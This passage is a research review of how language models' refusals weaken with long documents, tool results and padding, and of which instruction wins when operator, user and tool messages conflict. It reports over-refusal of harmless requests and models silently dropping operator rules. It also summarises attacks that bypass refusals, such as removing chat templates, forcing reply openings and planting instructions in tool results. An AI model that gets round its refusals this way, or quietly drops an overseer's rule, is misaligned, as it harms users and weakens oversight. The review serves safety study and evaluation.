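The argument from the causal mask holds at any context length, and also for the layers that replace softmax attention in some recent models, since these read from left to right too. The experiments on template tokens are a weaker guide to long contexts because they used short requests, sometimes with attack text or a role-play frame added. The claim that a long document weakens the harm signal before it reaches the template is an inference from these short prompts.

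Dilution and the finding that even neutral additions can reduce refusals are among the reasons to expect that a model can recognize harm without refusing. Fu and colleagues found failures to refuse in long contexts that also look like recognition without refusal, but they inferred this from what the models wrote and did not measure an internal harm signal.

On the other hand, attack text and role-play frames, unlike an ordinary document such as a contract, are designed to prevent refusal. The strongest current models may also carry a harm signal forward as reliably as they retrieve text. A direct test would measure the signal at the request and at the template as the document between them gets longer.

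In an agent session, every assistant message begins with its own template tokens. In the contract session, the model therefore has a new opportunity to refuse before each tool call and each reply, with the original request further back each time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have more tokens in which to change their decision, but reasoning doesn't guarantee refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li cite earlier role-play research in which models acknowledged a safety risk in their reasoning and then complied.

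### Refusing early or not at all

If two Llama 3 models didn't refuse at the start of a reply, they almost never refused later in it. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the models with 800 harmful queries under six kinds of attack and counted where refusal words appeared. The 8-billion-parameter model produced them within the first five tokens of 478 replies and later in only 2. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts were 441 and 2.

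The likely cause is the safety data, in which refusals nearly always come at the start of the reply, so the model gets little practice at stopping halfway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training. The training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the reply.

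Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. One adds training examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The other limits how much later fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which makes the fine-tuning less likely to erase the refusals.

Yuan and colleagues extended the first idea. For a harmful query q with a safe reply s and a harmful reply h, their training minimizes

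L = −log P(s | q, first k tokens of h) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, first t−1 tokens of h)

averaged over the training examples, with k chosen at random. The first term trains the model to give the safe reply after a harmful beginning of any length. The second trains it to produce "sorry" at every position in the harmful reply. Neither term rewards writing the harmful text itself.

This training reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 70B to 8.8%, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training. For Meta's own chat version of that model, it reduced the share from 34.9% to 2.2%. The chat model's average score on three tests of usefulness fell slightly, from 89.3 to 87.0.

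One of the six attacks removed the chat template. It succeeded against the original chat model 90% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time after the new training. Models can therefore learn to refuse without template tokens, so their reliance on these tokens comes at least partly from training. On the base version of Llama 3 70B, this attack succeeded 25% of the time after training with Qi and colleagues' harmful-start examples and 4% of the time after training with Yuan and colleagues' method.

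### Where to put refusals in training data

The position of the refusal sentence within training replies also affects how models respond to harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They moved only the refusal sentence in each safety reply and kept the explanation almost unchanged. The table gives the share of requests that two of the models answered, using two test sets each for harmful and harmless requests.

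| Model | Refusal sentence in training replies | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Beginning | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| | Middle | 3%, 3% | 58%, 52% |
| | End | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% |
| Mistral 7B | Beginning | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| | Middle | 3%, 2% | 57%, 58% |
| | End | 3%, 2% | 60%, 60% |

Training on replies that opened with a refusal made models decline harmless requests more often, such as how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim attribute this to the stock phrase, which models learn to associate with alarming words. Removing the refusal sentence and keeping only the explanation raised the share of harmless requests Llama answered to 71% and 60%, while it answered 2% and 6% of harmful ones. Their experiment examines habits learned from training data and doesn't test whether a model can stop after starting a harmful answer.

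Later work has tried to strengthen safety behavior further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented training examples in stages and measured how strongly the resulting models suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training on pairs of better and worse replies. The models also became better at resisting attacks that force the opening words of a reply. But these measurements stop at token 128, so safety behavior that is "deep" in this sense is still very near the start of a long report or program.

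Another approach is to read the harm signal while the model is writing. Leong and colleagues found that a harm detector built from Llama 3's template tokens also worked on the first 50 tokens of replies. When they used such detectors to strengthen the harm signal during harmful replies, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama 3 8B. They present this as a proof of concept that leaves the learned shortcut in place.

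*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the template tokens that introduce the assistant into the middle of a reply. The vectors at these tokens separated harmful from harmless replies much more clearly than the vector at the last ordinary token did, and the separation improved as the reply got longer. The same tokens introduce each new assistant message in an agent session, so they might reveal harm there too. This is a guess, because the added text in these tests was the reply itself, whereas a session could add thousands of tokens of unrelated tool results.

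### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a reply that is all blanks and fill it in over many steps, in any order. They predict each blank from the whole current sequence, including text that comes later, so the argument from the causal mask doesn't apply to them. They also make it possible to separate being early in the reply from being written early, which always coincide in ordinary models.

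In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the models LLaDA and Dream by fixing a short phrase of agreement or refusal at one point in a 128-token reply before the model started writing. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that were unsafe for each position of the phrase.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
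| LLaDA, safety-trained, agreement | 1 | 94 | 72 | 51 | 38 | 30 |
| Dream, safety-trained, agreement | 2 | 74 | 32 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86 | 8 | 17 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66 | 11 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |

Phrases near the start of the reply had the largest effect. But a refusal three quarters of the way through still halved the unsafe rate of the base LLaDA model, because the model filled in the earlier text with the refusal already in place. Position mattered more for Dream, where a refusal that late made little difference.

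When Wang and colleagues forced a refusal word into the text at different steps, the effect was strongest in the first few steps and mostly gone after the eighth in the base models. Refusal signals often appeared while the models were writing unsafe replies, even when the final text contained no refusal. In the safety-trained LLaDA, these signals appeared during 98% of unsafe replies, but the model committed to a refusal word in only 4%. In safe replies, the signals lasted almost three times as long, and the model committed to a refusal word in 98%. Making the models commit to early, persistent refusal signals made attacks less successful without retraining and largely preserved the models' usefulness.

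## Harmful requests placed before, inside or after long text

Few studies have directly compared harmful requests placed before and after a long document. Most keep the request in one place and change the amount or kind of text around it, or combine the results from several placements into one score.

### One score for both orders

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,543 cases, each of which pairs a document from the web with a risky instruction on a related subject. In one case, the document is about how Americans use the term "fake news", and the instruction is to write a false message about share prices. The documents average 5,424 words. Annotators wrote three instructions for each document, and the researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe reply.

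Sixteen models answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both replies were safe. Three GPT-4o mini agents judged the replies, and their joint verdict matched the human label on about 92% of 500 labeled replies. The models also answered each instruction without its document, and a single safe reply was enough for those cases to count as safe.

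GPT-4o scored 40.4% with documents and 73.7% without them, but part of that gap comes from the scoring. If a model gives a safe reply 73.7% of the time and its two replies are independent, both will be safe in 0.737² = 54.3% of cases, even if the document has no effect. The table applies the same calculation to other models, with all figures in percentages.

| Model | Instruction alone | Two independent replies at that rate | With document, safe in both orders |
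|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 52.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

A model's two replies to the same instruction are unlikely to be fully independent. Some instructions are riskier than others, so the replies will tend to agree, and the scoring probably explains less of the gap than the third column suggests. The document clearly made Llama 3.1 8B less safe, since the model scored about 42 points below what independent replies would give. For Mixtral, the scoring alone could account for the whole drop.

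The combined score also hides any effect of order. GPT-4o's 40.4% could mean that it was safe in the same cases both times, or that it was nearly always safe in one order and much less safe in the other. Lu and colleagues' only evidence on order is two examples, one from Claude 3.5 Haiku and one from Llama 3.1 70B. Each model complied when the instruction came before the document and gave a safe reply when the instruction came after. The researchers suggest that the long text distracted the models from the harm. This is consistent with a harm signal weakening over distance, but two selected examples can't establish how often models behave this way. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a red-teaming study, found more generally that models refused harmful requests less often when the requests came at the start of long harmless text than when they came at the end.

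### Related text matters as well as length

To find out what about the documents made models less safe, Lu and colleagues replaced the documents in 400 cases with random words or with documents on other subjects, keeping the length the same. All four models they tested were least safe with the original, related document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. In some unsafe replies, the models gave harmful details that the document didn't contain, so the researchers suggested that a related document can activate harmful knowledge the model already has.

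They also varied the length in 200 cases by cutting long documents down to the paragraphs most relevant to the risk. The two Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as more text was included. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but adding thousands more made little difference. If dilution were the cause, their safety should have kept declining. For these two models, the presence of related text seems to matter more than the amount.

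### What a safety prompt adds

Two published safety prompts raised the scores considerably. Self-Reminder reminds the model to answer responsibly, and Goal Prioritization tells it to put safety before helpfulness. The table shows the percentage of cases in which both replies were safe.

| Model | No safety prompt | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4 | 87.4 | 95.2 |
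| GPT-4o mini | 37.1 | 76.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 60.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 45.6 | 75.8 |

With Goal Prioritization and no document, GPT-4o gave safe replies 97.9% of the time. At that rate, two independent replies would both be safe 95.8% of the time. GPT-4o's result with the document was 95.2%, only 0.6 points lower, which leaves almost no gap for the document to explain. Qwen2.5-7B still had a gap of about 12 points after the same correction.

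These gains suggest that the models could recognize most of the harmful instructions with a long document present but often didn't act on that recognition by default. The prompts may also have just made them decline more requests of every kind. LongSafety can't distinguish these explanations because it contains no harmless requests.

### Agents with padded tasks

An agent can fail at a harmful task because it refuses or because it loses track of the work, and long inputs can affect both. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools and a harmless version of each task. They used the easiest form of the tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the tasks' difficulty.

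The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with one run at 800,000. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of task, or descriptions of other tasks. It went either between the system prompt and the task or after the task. But the main results on refusal come only from random tokens placed after the task.

In that layout, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but according to the results section it halved, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often near the limit of its context window.

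Neither GPT-4.1-nano's rise nor Grok's fall shows by itself whether the agent became safer. Let R be the refusal rate and C the average score on tasks the agent doesn't refuse, where 1 means it completed everything. The average amount of harmful work completed is then roughly

H = (1 − R) × C

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. Using those scores for C gives H = 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24 at 200,000 tokens. This threefold drop matches the one Hadeliya and colleagues measured on harmful tasks. Refusals account for a factor of about 1.6 and lost ability for a factor of 2. The calculation is approximate, partly because an agent that refuses midway still gets credit for the steps it has completed.

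Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. An agent that can complete almost no tasks does almost no harm, whether it refuses 10% or 40% of the time. Grok's falling refusal rate is still worrying because a model that kept its abilities at that length while refusing less would do more harm.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals. The larger GPT-4.1 sometimes refused even Hong and colleagues' harmless word-copying task.

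#### Before or after the task

For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, the researchers also compared random padding before and after harmful tasks. Scores fell faster when the task came first, far from the reply, which means the agents completed less of the harmful work. This is probably because they had trouble following instructions from so far back, which would affect harmless tasks too. The comparison measured task scores, so it doesn't show which order led to more refusals.

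The kind of padding also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano. When the padding came after the task, the model completed more harmful work with fiction than with any other kind, and the least with descriptions of other tasks, despite an instruction to ignore them. Padding with mathematics problems had a similar effect.

#### Refusals that come late

Some agents called at least one tool before refusing. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. An agent that runs a harmful search and then declines to post the results has already done part of the task, yet it counts toward the refusal rate the same as an agent that declined at once. However, each assistant message gives an agent a new opportunity to refuse, and delayed refusals show that agents sometimes use it.

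The study covered only four models, and three ran through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so the researchers couldn't rule out that a provider's safety filter affected the results. GPT-4.1-nano also judged its own refusals and those of every other model except GPT-5.

### Harmful aims inside a long text

Models are much better at declining harmful requests that are stated than ones they have to infer. Fu and colleagues inserted 100 harmful requests verbatim at random places in long books and ended each input with a neutral question about the inserted material. They then tested the same aims without stating them, so the model had to infer each aim from information in the text.

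A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the reply fully carried out the harmful aim, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. "Safe" replies therefore include refusals, partial answers and answers that didn't address the request. The table shows the percentage of safe replies for 5 of the 15 models and the average for all 15.

| Model | Stated aim, no filler | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Implied aim, no filler | Implied aim, 64,000 tokens |
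|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 97 | 33 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 95 | 56 | 42 |

With stated aims, 14 of the 15 models still gave safe replies at least 91% of the time at 64,000 tokens. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash, had already fallen to 72% at 16,000 tokens.

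Some of the safe replies may come from models that didn't find the request. The researchers also tested harmless requests in the same kind of text. GPT-oss-20b correctly identified 95% of them without filler and 75% at 64,000 tokens. At that length, 99% of its replies to stated harmful requests were safe, but it's unclear from this method how many were deliberate refusals. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 5%, so the sample for this check may have been small.

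Without any filler, average safety was 44 points lower when the aim was implied than when it was stated, and the gap grew to 53 points at 64,000 tokens. Most of this gap therefore has nothing to do with length. Length made a large difference to some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3-Next 80B became safer with longer inputs.

At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash gave safe replies only 6% of the time when the harmful aim was implied. Failure to find or combine the information doesn't explain the unsafe replies, because three models correctly identified such aims 95% to 100% of the time, even at that length.

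The position test covered only one model, GPT-oss-120b, and only harmful aims that were implied rather than stated. The model's safety changed little whether the relevant information was near the start, in the middle or near the end. Spacing had a larger effect, with the model replying safely 86% of the time when the relevant passages were next to each other and 68% when they were spread out. Spacing made hardly any difference for the smaller GPT-oss-20b. No comparable test covered stated requests, which safety training more often addresses.

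#### More reasoning and a safety prompt

Reasoning models gave safer replies when they reasoned for longer. When the harmful aim was implied and the input was 64,000 tokens long, GPT-oss-120b replied safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without filler text, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%, so additional reasoning helped more with long inputs.

The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b gives some idea of why. In 73% of cases at 16,000 tokens and low effort, the reasoning identified the aim of the request but didn't identify it as harmful. In another 20%, the model gave a warning and complied anyway. High effort reduced these shares to 13% and 10%.

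Instructing the model in the system prompt to consider the harm in the combined information also helped. Averaged over all lengths, this raised safety on implied aims from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Unlike the LongSafety experiments, this one also included harmless but sensitive requests. With the added instruction, GPT-5.2 declined 13.3% of these requests, up from 2.3%, and GPT-oss-20b declined 11.7%, up from 4.7%. GPT-4.1's rate fell slightly, so its gain in safety can't be due to declining more requests in general.

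#### Harmful passages in harmless tasks

A user can also ask a model to perform a harmless task, such as translation, on a text that contains harmful material. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models with 1,357 harmful passages and nine such tasks. When the task was translation, 51% of the passages on average led to a harmful reply.

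In this study, placing the harmful passage in the middle of the user's text drew more harmful replies from most of the models tested, but fewer from some weaker ones. Weaker models may overlook or drop material from the middle, which would make their output look safer. It is debatable whether a model should decline such tasks at all, since a content moderator may need a translation of an extremist text. The results are better evidence of whether models notice harmful material than of whether they refuse harmful requests.

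### Tool results that follow the request

In an agent session, the request usually comes first and tool results accumulate after it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models that can read images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Each test paired a harmful request with an image. With tools, every model more often failed to refuse, on all three sets of requests. The average failure rate rose by 5.7 points. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%, and for GLM-5V-Turbo from 38.7% to 51.3%.

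Among the requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it called no tools and became more common with each additional call. The researchers attribute this partly to dilution. But the models controlled how many tools they called, and a model that is going to refuse is unlikely to call another. Compliance may therefore lead to more tool calls, rather than the reverse.

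A second experiment is better evidence that position matters. When the researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. If that figure is relative, it is about 3 points, or half the increase that came with tools. But repeating the request also doubles its share of the input, so the improvement could come from less dilution as well as from the shorter distance to the reply.

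The tools' output seems to matter little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one, 34.2% compared with 34.0%. The fake tool still added an image and another step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of additional tokens from the effect of working as an agent.

Tool use also changed how refusals began. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52% of the replies with tools began by describing the image. In earlier tests, two Llama 3 models almost never began a refusal after the first few words of a reply. The newer models can evidently write a description first and still refuse, though they refuse less reliably when they use tools.

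### Why the results differ

These studies differ in their layouts and in what they count, as well as in their models.

| Study | Where the request or aim was | Length of added text | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Before and after a document, combined | 5,424 words on average | Cases with a safe reply in both orders |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Before padding for refusals, before or after it for task scores | Up to 200,000 tokens, with one run at 800,000 | Refusals and work completed, separately |
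| Fu and colleagues | Inside a book, stated or implied | Up to 64,000 tokens | Replies that don't fully carry out the aim |
| Takehi and colleagues | Before tool results | A few tool results | Replies that fail to refuse |

The models' age can't be the main reason the LongSafety results differ from those for stated requests. GPT-4o mini scored 37% on LongSafety and 97% on the test with stated requests, although that test used much longer text. Even without added text, it scored 64% and 100%, respectively.

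Differences in the requests probably explain much of this gap. Fu and colleagues took theirs from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests that has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. LongSafety includes less obvious cases, such as a request to rewrite an article so that it argues all wars are just, and it uses instructions chosen as the most likely to cause safety problems. The scoring also widens the gap, because LongSafety requires two safe replies while Fu and colleagues count even a partly harmful reply as safe.

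Newer models are not always safer either. When the harmful aim was stated, Gemini 3 Flash gave safe replies 55% of the time at 64,000 tokens, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when the aim was only implied, GPT-5.2 did far better than GPT-4.1. The newest models in any of these studies came out in April 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

A stated request in the middle of a book may have caused so little trouble because the question at the end of the input referred to it. The model had to find the request, which current models are good at, and finding it could make its harmful wording affect the reply despite the distance. When a long document or a series of tool results follows a request, there may be no later text that refers back to it. Repeating the request before the answer adds such text, which is consistent with the improvement that Takehi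 and colleagues measured.

When a harmful aim is only implied, no passage in the input states it, so the model may not clearly represent anything as harmful until it has combined the information. If the model reasons in writing, it can state the aim shortly before its reply, where distance is no longer a problem. This may be why more reasoning helped most in long inputs, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

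Different outcome measures can also make the same layout look safe in one study and unsafe in another. The red-teaming study found fewer refusals when the request came first, while the padded agents completed less harmful work when the task came first. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose putting the task first reduces refusals from 80% to 60% but also reduces the score on accepted tasks from 0.8 to 0.2. The average harmful work completed, counting refusals as zero, then falls from 0.16 to 0.08. If a stronger model had the same drop in refusals but kept its score at 0.8, the average would instead double to 0.32.

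## Which instruction wins when two conflict: order, role and label

In the contract session, the rule against sending contract terms outside the firm would conflict with a request for an email that quotes them. Developers usually want the operator's rule to take precedence, and some train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this ranking in 2024.

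A system prompt differs from a user's message in that it comes first, has a special role in the chat template, and usually reads like a policy. If a model ignores its system prompt and follows a conflicting instruction, it may be favoring later text, giving the system role too little weight, or responding more strongly to the other instruction's wording.

### How often the hierarchy fails

Models from 2024 often failed to put the system message above the user message, even in trivial conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible demands, such as all capitals and all lowercase. They put one demand in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. The six models obeyed a single demand 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When two demands conflicted, the models met only the system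 message's demand in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies, averaged over several versions of the prompts.

Some of these failures had little to do with rank. When both demands were in the user message, every model favored lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including formatting, translation and guarding a password. GPT-4o scored 91.9 on average when all the instructions were in one user message, 91.0 when they were in separate roles and didn't conflict, and 70.0 when they did conflict. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0 in the same three conditions.

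One of their comparisons hints that order matters. In two-turn chats with a formatting rule in the system message, models scored 59.5 on average when only the first turn contradicted the rule, and 17.7 when the latest user message contradicted it too. But the second condition also has more contradictions, so the drop may not come from order alone. In both benchmarks, the system message also comes before everything else, so the results can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its role.

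### The same words, delivered differently

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the words of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains a task and two to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. There are 240 scenarios for each of four choices: which tool to call first, where to put a file, which format to use for the output and which order to put three steps in. The other 120 scenarios are about whether to carry out an action or decline it.

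Instructions could come from the operator, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result or a note saved from an earlier session. The first two share the system message. Competing instructions were swapped between sources so that a model's tendency to favor a particular format or tool could not be mistaken for a tendency to favor a source.

The researchers ran 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They tested the Qwen models with and without written reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 configurations. The researchers scored 1,887,356 replies with code rather than a judge model. Unless noted otherwise, percentages from this study are shares of decided replies, which are those that followed exactly one of the competing instructions.

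Most of the instructions were a single line, and each trial was one short task. The results therefore cover message order and roles, but not rules thousands of tokens from the reply or rules that may weaken over many turns.

### Order within a message and between messages

Laddha and colleagues tested pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a user's request for values in backticks and a saved note specifying double quotes. They put the two instructions either in the same message as the task or in separate messages before it, and tried both orders. The first instruction won 72% to 95% of the time when the two shared a message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages.

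| Family | First line wins, same message | First line wins, separate messages | Operator's line wins when sent first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

The message boundary therefore reduced or reversed the primacy effect in every configuration. When the system message contained both the operator's line and the repository's, it showed the same primacy effect, and the second line won only 11% to 36% of the time. If an operator adds a correction at the end of a system prompt without removing the old rule, the old rule may still win.

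The position of the task line also affects which instruction wins. On Qwen 3, the later of two messages won 74% to 96% of the time when it came after the task, but 54% to 75% when both came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read a line after the task as a correction. That would fit ordinary training on conversations, where Zhang and colleagues note that models learn to follow the latest instruction when a user changes a request. But it doesn't explain why the first line wins when both instructions are in the same message.

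### How the model families differ

The table's last column comes from trials in which the operator's line conflicted with a later message from the user, a tool or the saved notes. On Qwen 3, the operator's line won only 6% to 17% of the time. When two of those other messages conflicted, the earlier one won 11% to 31% of the time, so the system role gave the operator's line no visible advantage.

The order of ordinary messages had little effect on which instruction the gpt-oss models followed, but they usually followed the operator. The operator's text goes in a "developer" message because their chat format reserves the system message for other information. OpenAI trained them to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, which probably explains much of the difference. Training may not explain all of it, since gpt-oss also has a different chat format and the family has only two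 models.

Size alone doesn't explain the gap. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the operator's line won 76% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 35% to 37% with the similarly large Qwen3.5-122B. But gpt-oss often followed neither, typically because it asked for missing content. When every usable reply counts, the operator's share is 51% for gpt-oss-120b and about 30% for Qwen3.5-122B. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, it drops from 63% to 35%, so how much that model appears to favor the operator depends heavily on which replies are counted.

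The operator's advantage also shrank in more realistic prompts. For 50 scenarios about tools and files, the researchers put each instruction in the middle of ordinary text, such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. The operator's share fell from 85% to 70% for gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% for gpt-oss-20b. Dilution or a lost-in-the-middle effect could explain this, although the competing instructions were inside longer texts too. Some Qwen configurations, however, followed the operator more often in these prompts.

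### One scenario in four layouts

Laddha and colleagues separated role from label by sending the operator's instruction either in the real system message or as a user message with the same text. Both versions began with a label such as "Repository configuration for this workspace." In one scenario, the model has to report how much of a program its tests cover. The instruction in the repository's configuration is to measure branches, while the one in a saved note is to measure lines. The researchers identify the model's choice by which of two tools it calls first.

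This scenario has four layouts, because the repository's instruction can come before or after the note and can have the real role or only the label. The task always comes last. The table shows the share of conflicts the operator's side won in each layout, averaged over all scenarios, for the largest model in each family with reasoning on.

| Delivery of the operator's instruction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.5-122B | gpt-oss-120b |
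|---|---|---|---|
| System or developer message, first | 22% | 42% | 75% |
| Labeled user message, first | 27% | 47% | 68% |
| System or developer message, last | 64% | Not possible | 88% |
| Labeled user message, last | 63% | 60% | 54% |

For Qwen3-14B, order accounts for nearly all of the difference. Moving the instruction to the end adds 42 points when it has the real role and 36 when it is in a labeled user message, while the role itself changes the result by 5 points or less. For gpt-oss-120b, the effect of the role depends on position. Moving the instruction to the end raises the result by 13 points for the developer message and lowers it by 14 for the labeled user message, so the developer role adds 7 points at the start and 33 at the end.

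Qwen 3.5's chat template rejects a system message that isn't first, so operators can't move it to the end. On Qwen 3, moving the real system message to the end raised its share by 20 to 48 points, but it won a clear majority in only 3 of 10 configurations. The same preference for later text would also make the model more likely to follow an instruction that a third party had planted in a recent tool result.

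#### Why the real role can do worse

When the task was to call a tool or write a file, an operator's instruction sent first did worse in the real role than in a labeled user message in all 26 configurations. This is how the difference varied by type of task, in percentage points:

| Family | Tool calls and file writes | Output format | Step order and declining actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −49 to −6 | −4 to +3 | −29 to 0 |
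| Qwen 3.5 | −30 to −9 | −4 to +13 | −27 to 0 |
| gpt-oss | −14 and −11 | +11 and +14 | +19 and +26 |

This result doesn't prove that the system role itself weakens a policy, because changing an instruction's role also changes its position relative to the tool descriptions. All three chat formats put those descriptions in the system or developer part of the input. An instruction with the real system or developer role is therefore next to them, while a labeled user message comes after them.

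The results for output format support this explanation, since those tasks had no tools to choose between and showed no clear drop in any configuration. But the tasks about step order and declining actions did have tools, and gpt-oss did better on them with the real role, so the tool descriptions can't be the whole explanation for that family. A test with the tool descriptions in a fixed place relative to the instruction would help settle this.

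### Conflicts among more than two instructions

Agents can receive conflicting instructions from more than two sources, and results for pairs don't determine which one will win. Laddha and colleagues show this with two imaginary models and three instructions, A, B and C. Each model has a random order of preference, with these probabilities:

| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
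| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

In both models, A beats B half the time, and A and B each beat C 70% of the time. When all three compete, A wins 50% of the time in Model 1 but only 20% in Model 2, a difference that no number of pairwise tests would reveal.

The researchers therefore tested how well results for pairs of instructions predicted results for sets of three and five. Accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the task line improved predictions in all 26 configurations. On Qwen 3, this position and the order of the instructions together closed 60% to 76% of the gap between guessing at random and knowing how often each source won in each order. On gpt-oss they closed only 6% to 32%, which again suggests that order explains less of that family's behavior.

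The order can also change while an agent works. In one trial, five sources each gave a different instruction for writing field names. Qwen3-8B called the configuration tool again before answering, then followed the instruction the tool returned. That instruction had been in the middle of the conversation, but the second call put a new copy right before the reply.

### Telling the model which instruction ranks higher

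Stating the hierarchy in general terms helped little in IHEval. Zhang and colleagues added a paragraph to the system message that listed the order of priority and told the model to follow it when instructions conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B's average score in conflicts rose only from 14.0 to 17.1, and GPT-4o's didn't improve.

Labeling the instructions themselves worked better. Geng and colleagues labeled the two demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to follow. GPT-4o obeyed the higher-ranked demand 71% of the time with this guidance in the system message and 75% with it in the user message, compared with 47% without the labels or guidance. Placement still mattered for the two smallest models, which did about 15 points better with the guidance in the user message.

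Laddha and colleagues put a priority number on each of two conflicting instructions and told the model to follow the one with the lower number. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning did so in 98.5% of decided replies, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies. Reasoning helped most of the larger Qwen models with this task. When no priority was stated, reasoning made most sizes of Qwen 3 follow the system message more often, but most sizes of Qwen 3.5 follow it less often.

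Operators can't count on a model to report a conflict between instructions. In the trials with two instructions, a search for set phrases found that at most 2.9% of decided replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user normally wouldn't learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

### Studies that found little effect of position

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it. The researchers gave five open models up to ten instructions at a time, mostly about format, length and keywords, in random order. Models generally followed instructions in the middle no less often than those at the ends. The paper doesn't give figures for each position, so a small effect in one model could be hidden.

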